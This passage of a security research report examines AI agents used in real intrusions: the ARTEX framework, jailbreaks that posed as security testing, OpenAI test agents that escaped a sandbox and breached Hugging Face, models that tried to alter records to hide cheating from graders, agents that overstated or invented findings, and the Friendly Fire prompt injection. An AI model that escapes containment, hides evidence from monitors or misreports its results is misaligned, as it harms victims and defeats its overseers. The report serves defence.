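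In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from visitors looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. One request contained an attacking agent's complete instructions.

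The instructions came with descriptions of about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling a network of hijacked machines. They also contained a jailbreak that presented the theft of secrets as routine programming. The agent had permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) also reports. A day later, a request came from another address for the model to decode a script that would have installed cryptocurrency-mining software, apparently on servers that handle camera video.

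Symantec's decoy ran none of this. The capture shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not that it ever worked for 100,000 steps or broke into anything. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent installed miners and stole credentials, which the decoy's evidence does not show. The article also notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers or victims there were.

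The total of 127,000 requests does not measure attacks by AI agents either. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a similar decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% of them were aimed at finding AI capabilities or exploiting models and agents. An internet search engine listed the decoy within three hours of its launch, and probing began an hour later.

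Zenity Labs describes another case, from 20 March 2026, in which someone sent a 140,000-character prompt to a server running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. The prompt contained the full instructions of Strix, the attack framework that kept its keys out of reach in the AgentTrap tests, and the target was a third party's live website. The prompt included an instruction never to mention Strix in anything sent to the target, but the model's host could still read the name. It also included a statement that the test was fully authorised, but the host could not tell from the prompt whether the website's owner had agreed.

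### What Amazon's decoys received

The ARTEX records that Amazon's MadPot decoys captured are better evidence of actual attacks, because they came from campaigns already under way. CJ Moses writes on the AWS Security Blog that the decoys captured them between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The operators were pooling stolen model keys. Amazon probably received records from the middle of a campaign because access details for a decoy entered that pool and agents then sent the decoy their ordinary work.

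According to Cybernews, the operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order and to prefer companies' live websites to personal projects. The agents also had to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Sample instructions ruled out government domains and targets in mainland China. These instructions show how much people planned at the start, but not how often anyone intervened later.

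Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China, partly because of the language of the prompts and the time-zone settings. Attackers can fake such clues, but that is less likely here than in traces left on a victim's server, because the operators probably didn't expect anyone else to read their instructions.

Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* notes that Amazon could not verify all the results in the records, so the results need more caution than the instructions do. An agent's memory may include a break-in that never happened, and the agent will keep sending that mistake to the model as fact.

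### Counting ARTEX consoles

Internet scans give a rough idea of how many people have installed ARTEX, but the published counts cover different things. The security company Arete gives the highest count, and Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives two figures.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 1,465 | Machines exposing an ARTEX console |
| Check Point | 1,608 | Live consoles open to the public internet |
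| Check Point | 2,557 | Systems that host ARTEX or once did |
| Arete | About 4,100 | Internet addresses that may host ARTEX |

About 650 of the machines Censys counted were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The other 815 or so installations look distinct. The 650 might belong to one operator, or to many customers of a company that sells ready-made installations, so a count of machines could greatly overstate the number of operators. But ARTEX doesn't need a public console, and a scan will miss most installations behind firewalls.

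Silas Cutler of Censys points out in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* that authorised testers rather than criminals may run some of the consoles. Censys found other software that it classes as a threat on 155 of the 1,465 machines. This suggests criminal use, but authorised testers also use many of the same tools.

Exposed files can give early warning if someone notices them. TechRadar reports that one ARTEX operator's directories had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings on that operator's attacks.

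### What ten exposed databases contained

Check Point's researchers found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases, including the operators' messages. These databases are the best public evidence of how much people direct the agents. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that operators often set a goal and then did little more than check progress or adjust priorities.

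Three of the campaigns show that an attack can become large even though little of what it produces may be useful. The figures in the table come from IT-Online and from Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

| Goal | What the agents obtained | What was usable |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | More than 300, with passwords | 3 |
| Login data for the game Honor of Kings | More than 190,000 sets | About 3.3% of a tested sample |
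| Cryptocurrency | 230 reported security findings | No money stolen |

About 1% of the certificates and 3.3% of the sampled login data were usable. The agents had broken into services and taken real data, but much of it had expired or did not suit the attacker's purpose, so these rates don't measure how often the attacks succeeded. Even at 3.3%, the game campaign may have produced about 6,000 working logins in five days.

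The cryptocurrency campaign had 292 objectives and produced 400,791 agent messages in four days, or about 1,700 messages per reported finding. The agents found real vulnerabilities and got into databases. But they sometimes treated a successful reply from a payment service's API as proof that they had stolen money, when it may mean only that the service received a valid request.

IT-Online reports that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. Spider's Web reports that when the first attempts earned nothing, the operator let the agents look for more victims on their own. Both accounts can be right if that permission was one of the 292 objectives, but then the operator returned at least once to change the plan. The databases don't record what an operator did in other programs.

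Failure cost the attacker little money. The certificate campaign processed about 36 billion tokens between 14 and 29 October, at an estimated cost of $700 to $1,500. That is two to four cents per million tokens, or $233 to $500 per usable certificate. At the same average price, a tarpit that made an agent process another ten million tokens would cost the attacker less than 50 cents. The tarpit's text might cost more than average because it would be new, and providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. Even so, a tarpit would harm such an attacker more by wasting time than by wasting money.

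### The exploit_agent server

On another exposed server, Google's analysts found exploit_agent, the system that used several language models to turn a security update into an attack. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that such an attack targets owners who have not installed the update, so the system was not necessarily finding flaws the developer didn't know about.

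The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing remote-control programs on web servers. Some scripts removed similar programs left by rival attackers. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. TechRadar reports that comments in a settings file were in Russian.

The code shows that someone designed the system to attack without human approval, and Google reports that attackers used it that way. The link to the stolen data is weaker because Google did not establish that an attack written by exploit_agent obtained it. The operator could have used the other scripts or done some of the work by hand. Google also did not say how many organisations were affected.

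Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, as Help Net Security reported in September. Attackers may have advanced quickly since then, but the operator of exploit_agent may also have been running it before anyone found the server.

The September report described a server for a system called Recon, which managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Like the exploit_agent server, it shows what the attackers had collected but not how many attempts failed.

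### Comparison with laboratory results

The laboratory and field evidence agree most clearly that agents can believe an attack has succeeded when it has not. In the laboratory, ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks set by Roh and colleagues. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents misread replies from real services, apparently without anyone trying to deceive them. This makes it more plausible that planted proof of success would also fool agents in real attacks. But Check Point gave no rate for these errors, so their frequency can't be compared with the laboratory rate of 25%.

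The evidence on safeguards also fits, though it comes from very few operators. Three of the ten installations Check Point studied had American models configured. The researchers saw safeguards interrupt work only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Tracebit tested context bombs on agents that each ran on a single model, so it did not measure their effect on an operator who switches models after a refusal. Context bombs could offer much weaker protection against such an operator.

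Success rates are harder to compare. In the Gingerbread House tests, ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 undefended applications, all with known vulnerabilities. Dividing the cryptocurrency campaign's 230 findings by its 292 objectives wouldn't give a similar rate, because one target may produce several findings, some findings may be minor, and nobody knows how many targets had a serious flaw.

No comparison is possible yet for decoys. All 59 of Tracebit's ARTEX runs touched a decoy, but a public honeypot does not record agents that recognised it and stayed away. ArtexPot's five live sessions have the same gap.

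Researchers might eventually use exposed consoles to get the missing count of how many agents find decoys and how many pass them by. ARTEX's database records the steps its agents try, so researchers could count both groups if some of the recorded targets contained decoys.

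## Evidence from investigations of real intrusions

An investigator with access to the victim's systems can compare what an agent tried with what it achieved, which honeypots and exposed attack servers rarely allow. The main cases date from September 2025 to November 2026. In each, the agents worked quickly and left many traces, and much of what they tried failed. In the espionage cases, a person chose the targets and often supplied decisions or information that the agents needed. Defenders sometimes noticed an agent days before anyone stopped it.

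### Anthropic's 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, more cautiously calls the group "likely China nexus". The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

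The group's software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences, which got them past its safeguards long enough to launch the campaign.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and sorting its contents, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

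Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based on the number and speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. It measures workload rather than the importance of each decision. An operator could have ended an attack by withholding approval, however many scans Claude had run. The percentage also depends on what is counted. Measured by working time, the operator's share in the two examples was between about 1% and 14%.

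Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic gives no error rate, but says the operators had to validate every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to do in a two-to-ten-minute review, so the operators either did more checking elsewhere or let some errors through. An operator used to invented passwords might also not realise that a failed password was a decoy.

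The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. Anthropic could ban the accounts because it ran the model as its own service. It could not have done so if the group had run a model on its own hardware. The bans may not have removed the intruders, since Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams.

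### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. No attacker was involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents had no direct internet access but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in that server and, from 8 July, used the server to reach the internet.

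The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and they uploaded datasets that made the company's servers reveal secrets and later run commands. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

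Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or directed them once they started. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model carried out most of the attack.

That persistence was also a weakness. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of this difference may reflect the extra time agents spent on hard tasks, because agents that reasoned for longer also used the board more. Brandwine similarly observed that agents given impossible tasks start trying to break out of their sandboxes.

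### More than 17,000 actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of these actions failed and "went nowhere".

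A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 4,914 of the actions, about 28%, to 9 and 10 July. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so the earlier actions were mostly escape and preparation rather than attacks on Hugging Face. The total includes only actions that investigators could recover.

The agents repeated one another's work. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 objects they left in two public repositories, including four separate systems for controlling hacked machines. OpenAI also found that agents in separate test runs reproduced attacks others had already worked out. The message board helped them share discoveries, but nobody divided up the work.

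Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulated the result. They could still do damage by accident. A few days before the intrusion, heavy agent activity made OpenAI's package server unavailable.

### Rebuilding the attack with AI

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company then ran AI agents over the full log to put events in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days the company would usually expect.

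Hugging Face had first tried to analyze the logs with leading models hosted on commercial services. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and they blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its systems. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

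This advice suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but any investigator who sends attack logs to a hosted model could have the same problem. Context bombs rely on similar blocks, so a company that planted one might be unable to analyze the logs with its own hosted model.

The fast analysis did not identify the attacker, and on 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI's account broadly matches Hugging Face's reconstruction, but the companies had worked together by then, so it is not a fully independent check.

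Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The last recorded actions were on 13 July, a week before OpenAI shut down the tests. Hugging Face therefore appears to have ended the intrusion before OpenAI, which owned the agents, knew about it.

### Storm-0940 and the 2,250 tenants

According to the FBI, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August 2026. ITmedia's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* reports that an early campaign against South Korean financial firms exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably one person in China, not a confirmed state group.

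Microsoft attributes a much broader campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) describes one part of it, in which the group's automated system tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. It failed more than 151,000 times, about 460 times per account, with a peak of 2,900 failures a minute.

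Microsoft also blames Storm-0940 for breaking into ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The number of victims is unclear because sources use the figure of 2,250 tenants to mean different things. A tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service. Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. The news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" them, and ITmedia, reporting on the FBI's alert, described them as accessible to the attackers.

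The figure is therefore best read as the number of tenants the group tried to enter or might have been able to enter. Microsoft says most of the targeting failed, although the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". It adds that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean anyone took data. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had compromised its existing backup archives, which it kept encrypted and isolated.

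In several cases, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. ITmedia describes an overlapping campaign in which attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. Help Net Security reports another case described by Microsoft, in which an agent went from searching GitHub for secrets to stealing data from a protected store in five minutes. These times have different starting points, so they don't show which attack was fastest. Microsoft says ARTEX itself needs little human interaction, but we can't tell from this how often Storm-0940's operators stepped in.

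### VAPOR PANDA's operator

The evidence of human involvement is much better for the VAPOR PANDA campaign, because CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from it. VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked espionage group, began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, it used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms.

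The published victim counts again measure different things. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers stayed active inside nine organisations after breaking in. It judged about 140 organisations compromised, some with only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The table compares this campaign with the two others that have similar counts.

| Campaign | Targeted | Judged compromised | Confirmed in detail |
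|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 | – | A handful |
| Storm-0940 | More than 2,250 tenants | "Many", no total | – |
| VAPOR PANDA | More than 200 | About 140 | Nine |

The agents' success rate was about 70% if they compromised 140 targets, and less than 5% if they compromised nine. The true number is probably well above nine, since investigators rarely get to examine every victim. But if any of the other judgements relied on the agents' own records, some of those successes may never have happened.

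The transcripts contain orders in Chinese labelled "human instruction". The operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and check which machines had security software. In one case the operator asked for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's own product, so at least there the wish to avoid detection came from a person.

The operator also supplied information that the agents might never have found. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body for which the operator provided a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory containing old authentication keys. The agent used these keys to read mailboxes and found settings for the organisation's private network. It then got in with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent combined this information quickly, but the attack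 relied on earlier thefts and on the victim not having replaced its keys.

At other targets, the agents pursued several routes at once and changed course when one failed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the average price paid by the certificate thieves Check Point described, those tokens would have cost roughly $27 to $58. The actual cost may have differed because VAPOR PANDA also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

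In another China-linked campaign, the attackers and their agent divided the work differently. Kaspersky found that Chinese-speaking attackers had broken into a network by hand, explored it for about a day and then waited two weeks before installing software that let an agent control the machine. The agent secured its access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. It reached administrator accounts after three to four days, some of which it apparently spent idle.

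### Agents that got in each other's way

Google and its security company Mandiant published details of several ARTEX intrusions on 30 October. In one, the agents generated 27 events in 23 seconds while checking what a stolen AWS account could do. In another, they wrote a test file to a Microsoft cloud service and deleted it in less than half a second. A script could be just as fast, so how the agents corrected their mistakes is better evidence of AI.

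ITmedia describes an example of those corrections. The agents got into a business system with valid credentials and tried to install a program that would let them run commands on the server. The attempt produced 240 log events, including errors suggesting that several sub-agents were working on the same goal and overwriting each other's files. After each error, ARTEX rewrote its scripts and tried again.

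This fits the design weakness NebuSec found in the laboratory, where ARTEX's workers did not pass warnings to each other. The evidence from the real intrusion is less certain, because the investigators inferred the conflict from the errors and could not read the agents' messages.

ARTEX also listed more than 110,000 objects in one company's user directory. In another case it used a business application's notification feature to send test emails to more than 1,300 employees, which could have alerted the company to the intrusion. Some of its attacks failed because the stolen account lacked the necessary permissions or because security software stopped ARTEX from moving to other machines.

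iTnews, reporting on these October cases, quotes Google's Rohit Nambiar as seeing no evidence of hacking with no human involved. By mid-November, Google had found exploit_agent, which wrote and launched attacks without human approval. That changes the answer for one part of an attack, but Google has not documented a complete intrusion that an attacker's agent carried out with nobody steering it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had already managed one without anyone intending it.

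### Trading stealth for speed

The investigations support the National Cyber Security Centre's view that agentic attack frameworks trade stealth for speed. According to Help Net Security, the centre found that the frameworks generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find. ARTEX made hundreds of guesses per account and emailed a whole workforce, and most of the recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion achieved nothing.

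Attackers can tolerate so much waste because each failed attempt costs them very little, and sometimes nothing. Mandiant investigated intrusions in which attackers ran up AI charges on a victim's cloud account. The charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst, according to Help Net Security. An attacker with 200 targets can also accept losing many of them, whereas a spy who has spent months on one ministry has more reason to be careful.

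The centre has warned that future frameworks may be quieter. Attackers can already vary the network addresses and browser labels that ARTEX presents to its targets. They also have many versions to work from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October, but that the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by late November.

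OpenAI's investigation suggests that models can also try to remove evidence of what they did when they have a reason to. During testing, its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. The models also stated their intentions in their written reasoning, which an outside defender could not have read.

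An agent that stays stealthy by waiting between attempts and leaving most objects alone would take longer, giving defenders more time. A more capable model could recover some of that time by making fewer mistakes, since an agent that needs 400 commands instead of 4,000 is both quicker and quieter. Today's noise comes partly from agents' errors, so defenders can't count on it lasting as models improve.

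### Why a detectable attack can still succeed

A simple calculation shows how an attacker can gain by being noisy. Suppose each command has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alert. A skilled person needs 400 commands to reach the goal and enters 40 an hour. An agent wastes nine commands in ten, so it needs 4,000, but it runs 1,500 an hour. The chance of at least one alert in n commands is:

1 − 0.999^n

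| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the goal | 10 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Chance of an alert | 33% | 98% |
| Average time left after the first alert, if there is one | About 5 hours | About 2 hours |

A security team that needs three hours to respond would usually stop the person if there was an alert, but would almost always be too late to stop the agent. The agent is therefore more likely to succeed, even though it is three times as likely to be noticed. If the team could respond in ten minutes, the agent would be less likely to succeed than the person, because its extra alerts would usually get it stopped. The calculation assumes that alerts are independent, but real ones are not, and a burst of failed logins is easier to spot than the same number spread over a week. It still shows why defenders need to compare their response time with the attack's duration, not just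 count the attacks they detect.

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team said the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got onto the internet through a different flaw.

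The third alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to stop the tests. That same day, agents running on another model had found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Its monitoring had detected the activity, but staff had not understood how serious it was, and their first repairs left other ways in.

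The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, which made the intrusion worse. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes another intrusion, in which an attacker started with an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. An attack may also continue after public exposure. CyberScoop reported that VAPOR PANDA's campaign was still active when CrowdStrike described it.

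Automatic responses can be much faster. The block in *Optional Traps* took a fraction of a second, which would be fast enough for any of these attacks if the agent touched a decoy early and the gateway identified it correctly.

Mandiant also recommends limits that work without an alert. A password that expires within an hour is useless to an agent that finds it a day later, and an intruder can do little with an account that has few permissions. Mandiant also advises limiting how many messages a business application can send, which would have kept ARTEX from emailing 1,300 employees whether or not anyone had recognised it as an AI agent.

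## How this research can help attackers

Research on hostile agents can help attackers in four ways. It can show operators which weaknesses to fix, help their agents recognise traps, supply tricks that also work on legitimate agents, and put working attack tools into circulation. The evidence is strongest for the tools, because criminals were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from laboratory tests, which show what attackers could gain from published work but not how much they have gained.

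### Telling operators what to repair

Researchers who publish a weakness usually explain how to fix it. For example, NebuSec and Pasquini et al. recommended keeping an operator's keys away from the worker that handles a target's files, and giving that worker few privileges. This advice helps criminals as much as authorized penetration testers, since both may run the same program.

Lawful defenders would lose less from these repairs than they might fear. Isolation mainly stops a defender from taking over the agent's machine, which a private company in the United States or the United Kingdom probably isn't allowed to do anyway. Defenders could still plant a password that sets off an alarm when the agent tries it. Police and intelligence agencies have more to lose, because they can sometimes lawfully enter an attacker's machine.

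A repair also has to reach the people who need it. When Alias Robotics learned of the flaw in CAI, it could fix the product for everyone who installed the update. Nobody can do that for ARTEX, because its developer announced on 8 October 2026, seven weeks before NebuSec published its findings, that there would be no further versions or support, according to The Standard's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. Each operator, or each person who distributes a copy, has to make the change separately. A coding agent could probably do much of the work, but many operators probably won't bother, given how many left their consoles open to the internet.

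### Teaching agents to recognise traps

In the tests in *Rouxii*, attacking agents identified 97% of known honeypots when the researchers told them what to look for, and 19% when they didn't. Both groups of agents ran on the same three models, which the researchers hosted themselves, and faced the same 11 network set-ups 12 times. Only their instructions differed, so an attacker who already has a capable agent could get the improvement with almost no extra effort.

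Caution usually costs an attacker more than this. In the CHeaT experiments, the most wary agents also rejected almost all the harmless material. Rouxii's informed agents mistook a genuine service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of systems are honeypots. The chance that a system flagged by such an agent really is one would be:

(0.05 × 0.97) / (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.007) ≈ 88%

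That is well above the 60% threshold at which the attacker in the earlier honeypot game should withdraw, so an attacker with Rouxii's error rates should take the warning seriously.

These rates apply to three open-source honeypots that researchers had already learned to recognise, and the false alarms come from one kind of genuine service. Decoys made for one site may be much harder to spot. Rouxii's failure against AgentSnare, which generates its fake computer during the attack, also suggests this, although that test was very small.

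Rouxii's agents also had to contact a service before they could judge it. Inside a company's network, where nobody has a reason to contact a honeypot, doing so can be enough to raise an alarm. If an agent recognises the honeypot and leaves, the defender loses the chance to delay or study it but may still have detected it. On the open internet, where scanners constantly contact services, a brief visit reveals much less.

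An agent that recognises a honeypot may also attack it. *Rouxii* shows that an agent could disable one honeypot while basic checks still showed it as running, and could change the false information that another displayed. The developers reported the flaws to the maintainers before submitting the paper, but many owners may be slow to install the fixes. *Rouxii* cites an earlier internet-wide survey that identified 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months.

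### Why traps wear out

A trap can lose its value even if its designer publishes nothing. Each agent that meets it may leave a record with its operator, and an operator who works out what happened can tell others. If each encounter has an independent chance q of exposing the trap, the chance that it is still secret after k encounters is:

(1 − q)^k

If each encounter has only a 2% chance (q) of exposing the trap, the trap has about a 13% chance of remaining secret after 100 encounters. Some traps are probably exposed sooner. In the *Say Shibboleth* comparison, agents that encountered a planted instruction often told their operators that the server was a trap.

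Publication exposes a trap sooner, but it also lets more defenders use it. Suppose a secret trap stops a share e₀ of attacks on n₀ networks, and a published one stops a smaller share e₁ on n₁ networks. If every network faces the same number of attacks, publication stops more of them when:

n₁ · e₁ > n₀ · e₀

Publishing a trap can make it less effective but still stop more attacks overall, if enough networks adopt it. If each network faces one attack, a secret trap that stops 80% of attacks on 10 networks stops eight. If publication cuts that rate to 20% but 1,000 networks adopt the trap, it stops 200. If only 30 adopt it, it stops six, fewer than if it had stayed secret. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for any of the traps in the laboratory tests. The comparison also leaves out who benefits, since a company that sells decoys gains from keeping a good one to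 its own customers even when publication would protect more people.

Attackers who know that traps exist may do worse if they don't know how to recognise them. *Rouxii* describes an experiment with 130 professional penetration testers, in which the researchers varied whether decoys were present and whether participants knew that they might be. Participants who had only heard about possible deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Tracebit saw a similar effect in AI agents, whose success fell sharply after a simple warning about decoys. Rouxii's agents, by contrast, benefited because they had information about specific products. A defender may therefore gain by announcing that a network contains decoys, provided the announcement doesn't help anyone find them.

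### Turning the same tricks on legitimate agents

Attackers can adapt traps built for hostile agents and use them against a company's own agents, which also read untrusted files and run commands. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated such an attack, which they called Friendly Fire, on coding agents that check other people's software for security problems. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes the attack.

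Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a widely used Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a hostile program disguised as an ordinary part of the project. The documentation made running the program seem routine, but contained no explicit instruction to run it that a safeguard might catch. They then asked an agent to test the library's security. The agent read the documentation, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. An attacker who planted such a program could then run code on the user's machine.

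The researchers wrote the attack for Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked unchanged on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but the agent ran the program anyway. This resembles the recognition–action gap in hostile agents, although here the models noticed a discrepancy without concluding that the program was malicious. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither model found them.

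Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack successfully many times but give no success rate. The demonstration ended as soon as the program ran, so it doesn't show what an intruder could have done next. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the attack needed an optional mode, in which a classifier approves commands it labels safe, and that nobody had reported criminals using the attack.

The security disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover attacks like this. Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither company had replied to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. By late August, Anthropic had made its version of the mode the default, and Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had still found an attack on it, which Rehberger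 estimated worked 80% of the time.

The AI Now Institute concludes that organisations should not use AI agents in sensitive work such as cyber defence and critical infrastructure. It argues that models can't reliably separate instructions from untrusted data, that intruders can escape from sandboxes, and that people who must approve every command stop paying attention. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf accepts the weakness but rejects the conclusion. Mahammadli blames the common practice of letting one process read untrusted data, run commands and reach sensitive systems, and recommends separating those powers.

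Friendly Fire can't settle this disagreement, because Milanov and Khlaaf did not attack an agent whose powers were separated. Their evidence does support a narrower rule, that an agent able to run commands and reach valuable secrets should not inspect code from strangers. A criminal who followed this rule would make their own agent harder to hijack.

Research on trapping hostile agents probably added little to this danger. NebuSec used an approach similar to Friendly Fire's against ARTEX four months later, so criminals could already have read how to use it on coding agents. Friendly Fire also had predecessors, including Agentjacking in June, in which a fake bug report tricked coding agents 85% of the time, according to The Hacker News. In May, the maintainer of a software-testing tool planted an instruction for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code caught it, but according to the AI Now Institute,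 some other agents did not.

### Putting attack tools into circulation

To study hostile agents, researchers have to build them or run ones built by others. If such a tool becomes public, attackers can get it too. ARTEX was meant for authorised penetration testing, not for research on attackers, but its history is the best available evidence of how quickly attackers can get hold of a public tool.

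Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it in August. On 7 October, CrowdStrike linked it to attacks on South Korean banks. The developer closed the project the next day. By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, or forks, according to Help Net Security.

In the closing statement, Autumn-27 said the aim was to help organisations test and improve their security. The Standard reports that the developer opposed illegal use, accepted no responsibility for it, and did not mention the bank attacks directly. The stated aim is plausible because honest testers use very similar programs. But after releasing the tool to everyone, the developer could not enforce that aim or recall the copies.

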